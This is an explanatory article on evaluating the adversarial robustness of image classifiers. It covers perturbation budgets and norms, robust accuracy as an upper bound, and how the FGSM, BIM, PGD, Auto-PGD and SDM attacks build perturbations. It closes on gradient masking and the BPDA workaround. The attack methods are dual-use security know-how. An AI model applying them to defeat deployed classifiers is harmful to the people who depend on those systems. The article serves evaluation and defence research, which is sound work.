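# Evaluating adversarial robustness across attack strengths, and what averaged scores conceal

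## Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that an attacker computes to make the model err. Researchers have studied these perturbations most in image classification, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice. For example, a model may label a photograph of a cat as a truck after the attacker alters it, even though a person still sees a cat. A robustness evaluation measures how well a model withstands such changes, usually as a single percentage called robust accuracy. This percentage depends heavily on how large a change the evaluators allowed and how hard they searched for a harmful one. It is also an average, so it can hide variation among the results it combines.

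### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label C(x) from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class, converting the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picking the class with the highest probability. Most tests use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels, also with 10,000 test images. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images, though evaluators often use a sample of only 1,000.

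The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and 0.1 gives 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list with one number per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, also produces this list in a single pass.

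A network can be vulnerable even if each entry in the gradient is tiny. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that the effects of changing each pixel value add up, so the total effect grows with the number of values even though the change to each stays the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the gradient entries have an average magnitude of 0.02, and the attacker moves every value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.03 ≈ 1.8, enough to lower the probability of the true class from 0.7 to about 0.11.

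The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a proxy for that. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each classifies the input correctly with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the true class 0.48 and a single other class 0.52, the loss falls to 0.73 but the label is wrong.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual definition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small perturbation budget ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true label.

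Definitions of an adversarial example vary. Some authors also require that the model classified x correctly before the attack. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image that an attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The earliest formulation for neural networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, had no budget. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) restate it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker looks for the image closest to x that receives a chosen wrong label. Researchers still use both this search for the smallest change that fools the model and the search for the highest loss within a budget.

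Most robustness evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees less, perhaps only the predicted labels. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse.

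### Measuring the size of a change

The distance D is nearly always one of four ℓp norms of the perturbation δ = x′ − x. Take an image of three grey pixels and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0):

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
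- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

Two other perturbations of the same image come out in a different order under each norm.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| (0, 0, 0.07) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows the faint change to all three pixels but not the strong change to one pixel. An ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows only the strong change.

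The ℓ∞ norm is the most common choice, and its budget, ε, is usually a multiple of 1/255. In a standard 8-bit image, each colour channel of each pixel holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Most software divides these values by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and neighbouring levels are about 0.0039 apart. A budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attack change each value by up to eight levels. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since the result must still be a valid image.

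Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list the usual perturbation budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers*. For CIFAR-10 they are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞; for ImageNet they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. A budget in one norm has no fixed equivalent in another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Using the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a single value changes it by 127 levels, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

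Papers also use different pixel scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST values run from 0 to 1, while the CIFAR-10 values run from 0 to 255, according to the companion *cifar10 challenge* (2017). On the 0 to 255 scale, the MNIST limit is 76.5, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Kurakin and colleagues also work in whole levels, with ε from 2 to 128.

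Normalisation also changes the scale of ε. Many networks subtract the mean of the pixel values and divide by their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. Goodfellow and colleagues use three scales in one paper: ε = 0.25 on MNIST values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and ε = 0.007 on an ImageNet network whose input conversion makes 0.007 equal to one 8-bit level. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be almost two levels. Readers therefore need the norm and the pixel scale to interpret an ε.

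Small mismatches persist even where everyone means to use the same budget. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, seven of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries are marked as using 0.031, or 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of the seven leads the model below it by 0.06 percentage points, which is six test images.

The attacks described so far all fall within the ℓp setting, which Carlini and colleagues call highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They still use it because claims about it are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

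### Three percentages

Let the test set hold N images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly:

clean accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{C(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

Robust accuracy demands a correct answer for every perturbation within the budget that leaves a valid image:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

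The allowed perturbations include δ = 0, so an image cannot count as robust if the model misclassifies the unaltered version. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Attack success rate belongs to one particular attack A, which turns xᵢ into A(xᵢ). In the version of Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, it counts only the M images that the model classified correctly before the attack:

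attack success rate = (1/M) Σᵢ 1{C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ}

Attack success rate and robust accuracy are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Mądry and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack. Of 10,000 test images, the network classifies 8,730 correctly before the attack and 4,580 after it. If the attack corrected none of the original errors, it caused 4,150 new ones, a success rate of 4,150/8,730 = 47.5%. The network misclassifies 54.2% of all images under attack, so subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 52.5% and overstates its robust accuracy. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all N images instead of the M images classified correctly before the attack, so even success rates from the same paper can have different denominators.

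### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Exact robust accuracy is infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so evaluators run attacks instead. An exact figure would require checking, for every image, whether any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that this is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

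A successful attack produces an image within the budget that the model misclassifies, which anyone can confirm by running the model once. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, because the failure shows only that one search didn't find it. Images on which the attack fails are all counted as robust, so accuracy under attack can be higher than the true robust accuracy but not lower, provided that images the model misclassified from the start count as errors.

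The upper bound that an attack places on robust accuracy can stay loose for years. In the *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry's group invited attacks on one fixed MNIST network at ε = 0.3. In the group's own entries from November 2017, FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, left the network with 96.36% accuracy. PGD, which takes many, reduced accuracy to 92.52% with 100 steps and to 89.62% with 50 random restarts. By August 2021 the best submission had reduced it to 88.00%. At least 836 of the 10,000 test images therefore withstood FGSM but were not robust.

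This happens with many networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Using a version of the set that needs slightly more computation, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one classifier. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but it also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, one CIFAR-10 model had the highest score under AutoAttack, 75.28%. A further attack lowered its score to 73.10%, and it ranked second, behind a model at 73.71%.

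Certification methods prove for some images that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and the share of such images is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues warn that this bound is often far too low, especially for models not trained for certification. For models that are, it can be close to the upper bound given by attacks. One RobustBench entry has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 test images. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the standard model on the same leaderboard.

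Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack succeeds, which no list of failed attacks can establish. Random testing is even weaker evidence, since an attacker can use gradients to search for failures that random trials would rarely find. In their example, a system that fails once in a billion random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million random trials.

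### Budget and effort

"Attack strength" has two meanings. Mądry and colleagues write of adversaries "of different strength" when they vary ε, the permitted size of the perturbation. Dong and colleagues define attack strength as the number of iterations or model queries, and treat ε as a separate axis. It is clearer to call ε the budget and the thoroughness of the search within it the effort. Effort includes the number of steps, their size, the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

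A larger budget permits more perturbations, so the true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level. More attack effort within the same budget doesn't change the true robust accuracy, but it improves the estimate. With the budget fixed at eight levels, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. The network was equally robust in all three runs, and only the 45.8% figure is of much use as a description of its robustness.

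Dong and colleagues count a model that falls to zero accuracy after 100 attack iterations as more resistant than one that falls to zero after 10, although the worst-case accuracy is zero for both. This comparison fairly describes how much computation the attack takes, but it is a poor reason to call a model safer because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The number of iterations is also an unreliable measure of effort. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations, so a long run may search little better than a short one.

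### What an evaluation can average over

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over perturbations for each image, then the mean over images. That mean also averages over classes, so it can hide that a model is much weaker on cats than on trucks. Evaluators often add further averages. They may report the mean accuracy over several attacks, although an image is not robust if any one of those attacks breaks it. They may average over norms or a range of budgets to summarize a whole table in one figure. They may also average over training runs, since the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different network with its own robust accuracy.

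## How FGSM, BIM and PGD construct a perturbation

Average robustness scores are calculated from attacks on individual images. Many published scores come from three attacks introduced between 2014 and 2017, each extending the one before. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many small steps, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps from a random starting point. All three search for the perturbation that raises the loss the most within a fixed budget ε, usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

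### FGSM and the linear model

The first searches for adversarial examples in neural networks used a slow, general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM as a faster replacement, deriving it from an argument about linear models.

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant b. The result is a score, w·x + b. If the score is positive the classifier predicts the first class, and if it is negative the second. Suppose the first class is correct. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the score by

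w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is smallest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes it −ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible fall in the score is therefore

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. No other perturbation within the budget does better.

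A linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives an input a score of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation that lowers the score most is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). It lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is ε times the weights' ℓ1 norm of 3.5. The score drops to −0.05 and the prediction flips. With ε = 0.08, the score would fall by only 0.28 and the prediction would not change. The exact threshold for this input is 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086, and for a linear model it can be calculated without a search.

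The signs of the changes matter as much as their size. There are eight ways to move all three values by 0.1, and the second best lowers the score by only 0.25, which is not enough. In high dimensions, random signs have far less effect than the best ones. With n weights of equal magnitude m, the best perturbation changes the score by εmn, while random signs typically change it by about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the best perturbation changes the score about 55 times as much.

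Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which the method is exact. They trained the classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss L nearly is: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ. The gradient takes the place of the weights. The attacker now wants the sum to rise instead of fall, which gives FGSM:

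x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function returns 1 for positive gradient entries, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zeros. Every input value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε, whether its gradient entry is 0.5 or 0.0005. The attack needs only one pass of backpropagation. At ε = 0.25, a neural network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. They devised FGSM to show this, not to measure robustness, as Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later stressed.

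### How one step can fail

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image still pointing toward higher loss at a distance of ε. Suppose that ε is 0.1, that moving an image by δ along some direction raises the loss by δ(0.12 − δ), and that the model makes an error whenever the rise exceeds 0.003. The slope at the original image is positive (0.12), so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 0.1. This step overshoots the peak in loss at δ = 0.06, so the rise is only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and the attack fails.

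An attack that takes steps of 0.02, and computes the slope again after each one, gets there:

| Step | δ | Rise in loss | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0032 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0 |

The second step already causes an error. The third reaches the peak, where the slope is zero and the attack stops.

The model errs for any δ between about 0.036 and 0.084, so FGSM succeeds with a budget of 0.08 but fails with a budget of 0.1. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as the budget grows, even though true robust accuracy cannot.

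### BIM

Kurakin and colleagues turned this idea into BIM in 2016. The attack starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. The clipping brings every pixel value back to within ε of its original and to within the valid range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That means 10 steps for ε = 8 and 36 for ε = 32, enough for a value to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare. They chose the rule by rule of thumb, to keep the computation manageable.

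"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a standard network and perturbation budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 pixel levels. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32, and fell to almost zero only towards ε = 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable even to people. The long plateau would be expected if many of the larger steps overshoot. BIM was the stronger attack for ε below 48, after which it stopped improving.

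Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which steps against the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label to make that label more probable. They targeted the class that the network considered least likely, to produce more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. This version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

### PGD and the random start

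Mądry and colleagues placed these attacks in a more general setting in 2017. Finding the worst perturbation within a budget is a constrained optimisation problem, and a standard method for such problems is projected gradient descent: take a gradient step, then move to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. (The attack climbs the loss, so strictly it descends on the negative of the loss.) Written this way, the update is

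xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection, the move to the nearest allowed point.

For an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each value separately, as BIM does. If a red value starts at 120 with ε = 8 and has already reached 127, a step of two levels takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead. The perturbation (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so under a budget of 0.5 it becomes (0.3, 0.4). The attack also steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, rather than along its signs.

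In the ℓ∞ case, BIM and PGD differ only in that BIM starts at the original image and PGD starts at a random point within the budget. Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical and advise evaluators to pair one of them with a different kind of attack instead of reporting both. Croce and Hein use "PGD" for both starting points, so a results column labeled "PGD" may contain what Kurakin and colleagues would call BIM.

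A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading. It also allows restarts, in which the evaluator runs the attack several times from different points and counts the image as robust only if every run fails.

How much restarts help depends on whether different starting points lead to different results. Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points, and recorded the final losses. For each image, the losses clustered tightly without outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss function seemed to have many local maxima of nearly equal value, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

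Their own accuracy figures show that restarts matter all the same. These are for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Twenty restarts of 100 steps lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more than a single run did, a difference of 250 of the 10,000 test images. This is compatible with the clustered losses, because if an image's losses all fall close to the point where the label changes, a very small difference between two runs decides whether the attack succeeds.

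### Step size and number of steps

The step size and the number of steps together limit how far an attack can travel. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found PGD to be weaker than FGSM on a small network that classifies internet traffic. They averaged the network's accuracy over budgets ε from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01. PGD became the stronger attack only with steps of 0.05, which lowered the average to 0.679. They attribute the result to clipping at small budgets and regard it as specific to tabular data after normalisation. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of at most 0.1, so at budgets above 0.1 PGD could not reach the edge of the allowed region, which FGSM reaches in one step. The same would happen on images. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of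 steps, which lets PGD reach the edge, but only if no step goes in the wrong direction.

Steps can also be so large that the attack jumps back and forth across the peak of the loss. In the example with the loss δ(0.12 − δ), steps of 0.04 take the attack to 0.04, then to 0.08, and it alternates between those two points forever. The rise in loss is 0.0032 at both, so the attack never reaches the peak of 0.0036. With steps of 0.05, it alternates between 0.05, where it succeeds, and 0.1, where it fails. An attack that returns its last point would then succeed after an odd number of steps and fail after an even number. Returning the best point found along the way is safer.

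Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 with steps of two levels. Seven steps cover 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 wide, so a perturbation value that starts at −8 can reach only +6. Twenty steps cover 40 levels, enough to cross the range and reverse direction. *CARD* (2026), a study of how to transfer robustness from a large network to a small one, still reports PGD with 20 steps of 2/255, along with FGSM and AutoAttack.

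### Checking convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps. The curve should level off, and doubling the steps should then change nothing. The 40-step attack on the MNIST network had not converged by this test, since 100 steps lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points. For budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect convergence within 100 or 1,000 steps of one pixel level each, though they cite a case that took a million. They also suggest trying at least ten random starts, at least once, to see whether the result changes.

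Evaluators often run fewer attack steps to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of the usual 100, on the grounds that vulnerable images tend to fail early and further steps hardly affect the rest. That may well be right, but checking it requires running the other 60 steps on some of the images.

A converged attack can still be a weak one. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) lists the accuracy of several CIFAR-100 networks under increasing effort, with AutoAttack in the last column. The three rows here are networks from different training methods:

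| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 29.95% | 29.37% | 28.98% | 25.70% |
| FGSM-CKPT | 8.89% | 7.25% | 5.31% | 3.16% |
| NuAT | 20.45% | 18.44% | 16.41% | 16.94% |

For the first network, going from 10 steps to 20 lowers accuracy by 0.58 points, and going from 20 gradient computations to 500 lowers it by only another 0.39. PGD has nearly levelled off by then, but AutoAttack lowers accuracy by a further 3.28 points. The other two networks would fail the doubling test, since their accuracy keeps falling with every increase in effort. For NuAT, accuracy is lower under PGD with restarts than under AutoAttack.

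Two networks can have similar loss curves under attack at one perturbation budget (ε) and very different accuracies at a larger one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks had gone through adversarial training, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. In attacks at ε = 0.1, their average loss curves looked alike, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. At ε = 0.2, the first network kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones. However, this conclusion compares loss curves at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2. The similar curves are unsurprising, since the accuracies at ε = 0.1 were also similar.

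Durgule considers the number of steps before the first error a better guide. The network without adversarial training mostly failed at the first step, while the network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps. Durgule also measured how well successive gradients line up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. A single large step is least reliable when, as in the second network, the gradient at one step is a poor predictor of the gradient at the next. The evidence comes from one dataset and one small architecture.

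### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein tried to remove the need for evaluators to choose a step size. PGD with a fixed step size stalls early and doesn't take into account how many steps remain. Their Auto-PGD starts with very large steps, to explore, and shortens them when progress slows. The only setting left to choose is the total number of steps.

The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the intervals get shorter. The algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

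- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 levels and falls to 1/16 of a level if every checkpoint triggers a halving.

Auto-PGD also has momentum, so each move partly continues the previous one. The algorithm first computes an ordinary PGD step from xₜ to a point z. It then moves 75% of the way to z, adds 25% of its previous move, and projects the result. On the loss δ(0.12 − δ) with ε = 0.1, the first step lands on 0.1, where FGSM failed. The second goes back too far, to −0.025. The third lands on 0.0375, where the loss has risen by 0.0031 and the model errs. Without momentum, steps of this size would alternate between the two edges until the algorithm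 first halved the step size.

The second change concerns the loss. For a true class y with probability p(y), the gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p(y) − 1)∇z(y) + Σ p(i)∇z(i)

where z(i) is the score of class i before the network converts scores into probabilities, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is extremely confident, p(y) rounds to 1 and every other probability to 0, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking. A network can get there merely by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which changes none of its predictions.

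Carlini and Wagner had earlier used a margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the true score, which is positive exactly when the model errs. It avoids the rounding problem but still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference of scores, so that the scale cancels out. They call the result the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, "logits" being the usual word for these scores:

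DLR = −(z(y) − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a network gives the true class a score of 3 and the other two classes scores of 1 and 0, the cross-entropy is 0.17, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying all three scores by 100 makes the cross-entropy 0 to within rounding and the margin loss −200, but leaves the DLR loss at −2/3.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks: three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, and with DLR on 35. The exceptions were mainly networks with gradient masking, where extremely large steps worked best. The average accuracy over all 43 networks separates the effect of the step size from that of the loss:

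| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The better step-size rule lowers accuracy by 1 or 2 points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers it by 4 to 5.5 points. The margin loss does about as well as DLR on average, but on individual networks it can be up to 21 points worse and is at most 5 points better.

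### High losses without errors

Cross-entropy's second weakness is that it is only a proxy for a wrong label, which a better step size cannot fix. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this mismatch matters. In one of its examples, a perturbation with a loss of 1.196 fails, while another perturbation of the same image succeeds with a loss of 1.057.

On one adversarially trained network, PGD failed and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 190 CIFAR-10 images. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the successful ones. The estimated frequency of such cases was 1.5% to 3% across settings, and competing models in this field often differ by less.

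Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) uses PGD's update but changes the loss between stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage maximises a ratio. Its numerator is the strongest wrong class's probability minus the true class's, and its denominator depends on the gap between the strongest wrong class and a class further down the ranking. This lowers the probabilities of lower-ranked wrong classes one after another, so that the probability lost by the true class goes to one wrong class instead of several. A run of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage. SDM failed on 20 of the 190 images on which PGD had failed.

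Liu and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with 500 steps per attack. Auto-PGD had ten restarts of 50 steps. They report the share of all test images that the network misclassifies, and subtracting it from 100% gives the accuracy under attack. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training:

| Training method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
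| Standard adversarial training | 43.45% | 43.72% | 42.72% | 41.21% |
| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 50.63% | 45.57% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 52.34% | 47.08% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 54.04% | 48.96% |

SDM gives the lowest accuracy in every row, on average 4.2 points below Auto-PGD. Much of that gap probably comes from the loss function. Auto-PGD's results are close to PGD's, which suggests that it used cross-entropy, and Carlini and Wagner's older attack closes more than half of the gap in three of the four rows. The choice of attack also affects how the training methods compare. MART's measured advantage over standard adversarial training falls from 8.1 points under PGD to 4.4 points under SDM.

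SDM also needs few steps: 20 steps reduce the accuracy of the network in the first row to 41.66%, lower than PGD does with 500. SDM is slightly weaker than AutoAttack on average but uses 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet network, SDM took 3 hours and AutoAttack took 112, and their results differed by 0.2 points.

SDM's advantage does not hold at every budget. In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead at 16/255 and above, where both attacks break more than 92% of the images, although they write that SDM is the strongest attack at all the budgets they tried. SDM also brings back the kind of tuning that Auto-PGD removed, because the user must choose how to divide the steps among cycles and stages. Liu and colleagues chose the division by trial on some of the same networks they used for the comparison. The division matters most in short runs. With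 ten steps in total, five stages of two steps broke 52.78% of the images on the MART network, while two stages of five steps broke 48.22%.

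## Failed attacks that look like robustness

A gradient-based attack can use sensible steps, run to convergence and still fail because the model's gradients do not lead to the harmful perturbations that exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. Many published defences (changes to a model or its training meant to make it robust) turned out to rely on it. Their measured accuracy was high because the attacks had failed, and their true robust accuracy was often close to zero.

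### How a model loses useful gradients

The simplest cause is an output so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, a problem the DLR loss avoids. FGSM then multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the original image, while PGD stays at its random starting point however many steps it takes. Both measure little more than clean accuracy. The harmful perturbations still exist, because scaling down the model's scores would restore the gradient without changing any predictions.

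Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network to produce outputs of this kind. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the defence's original evaluation on 100 images and measured 95% accuracy. When they computed the gradient from the scores instead of the probabilities, accuracy fell to 1%.

Gradients can also become tiny without reaching zero, for instance in a very long computation. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per stage, and a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰. FGSM still works in principle, because it uses only the gradient's sign, but an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient hardly moves. Pintor and colleagues found this error in an evaluation of a defence that detects and rejects suspicious images. Accuracy was 77% under PGD with 50 proportional steps, but 1% with 100 steps of a fixed length.

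Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.63 and 0.64 both become 0.6, so a very small change has no effect and the derivative is zero. But if an attacker raises a pixel by 0.02, from 0.64 to 0.66, the classifier's input rises by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.7. FGSM and PGD still get a gradient of zero or an error message.

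*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a way around operations such as rounding that block useful gradients. BPDA runs the network forward as usual, including the rounding, but on the backward pass it replaces the rounding with a similar smooth function, often one that returns its input unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little.

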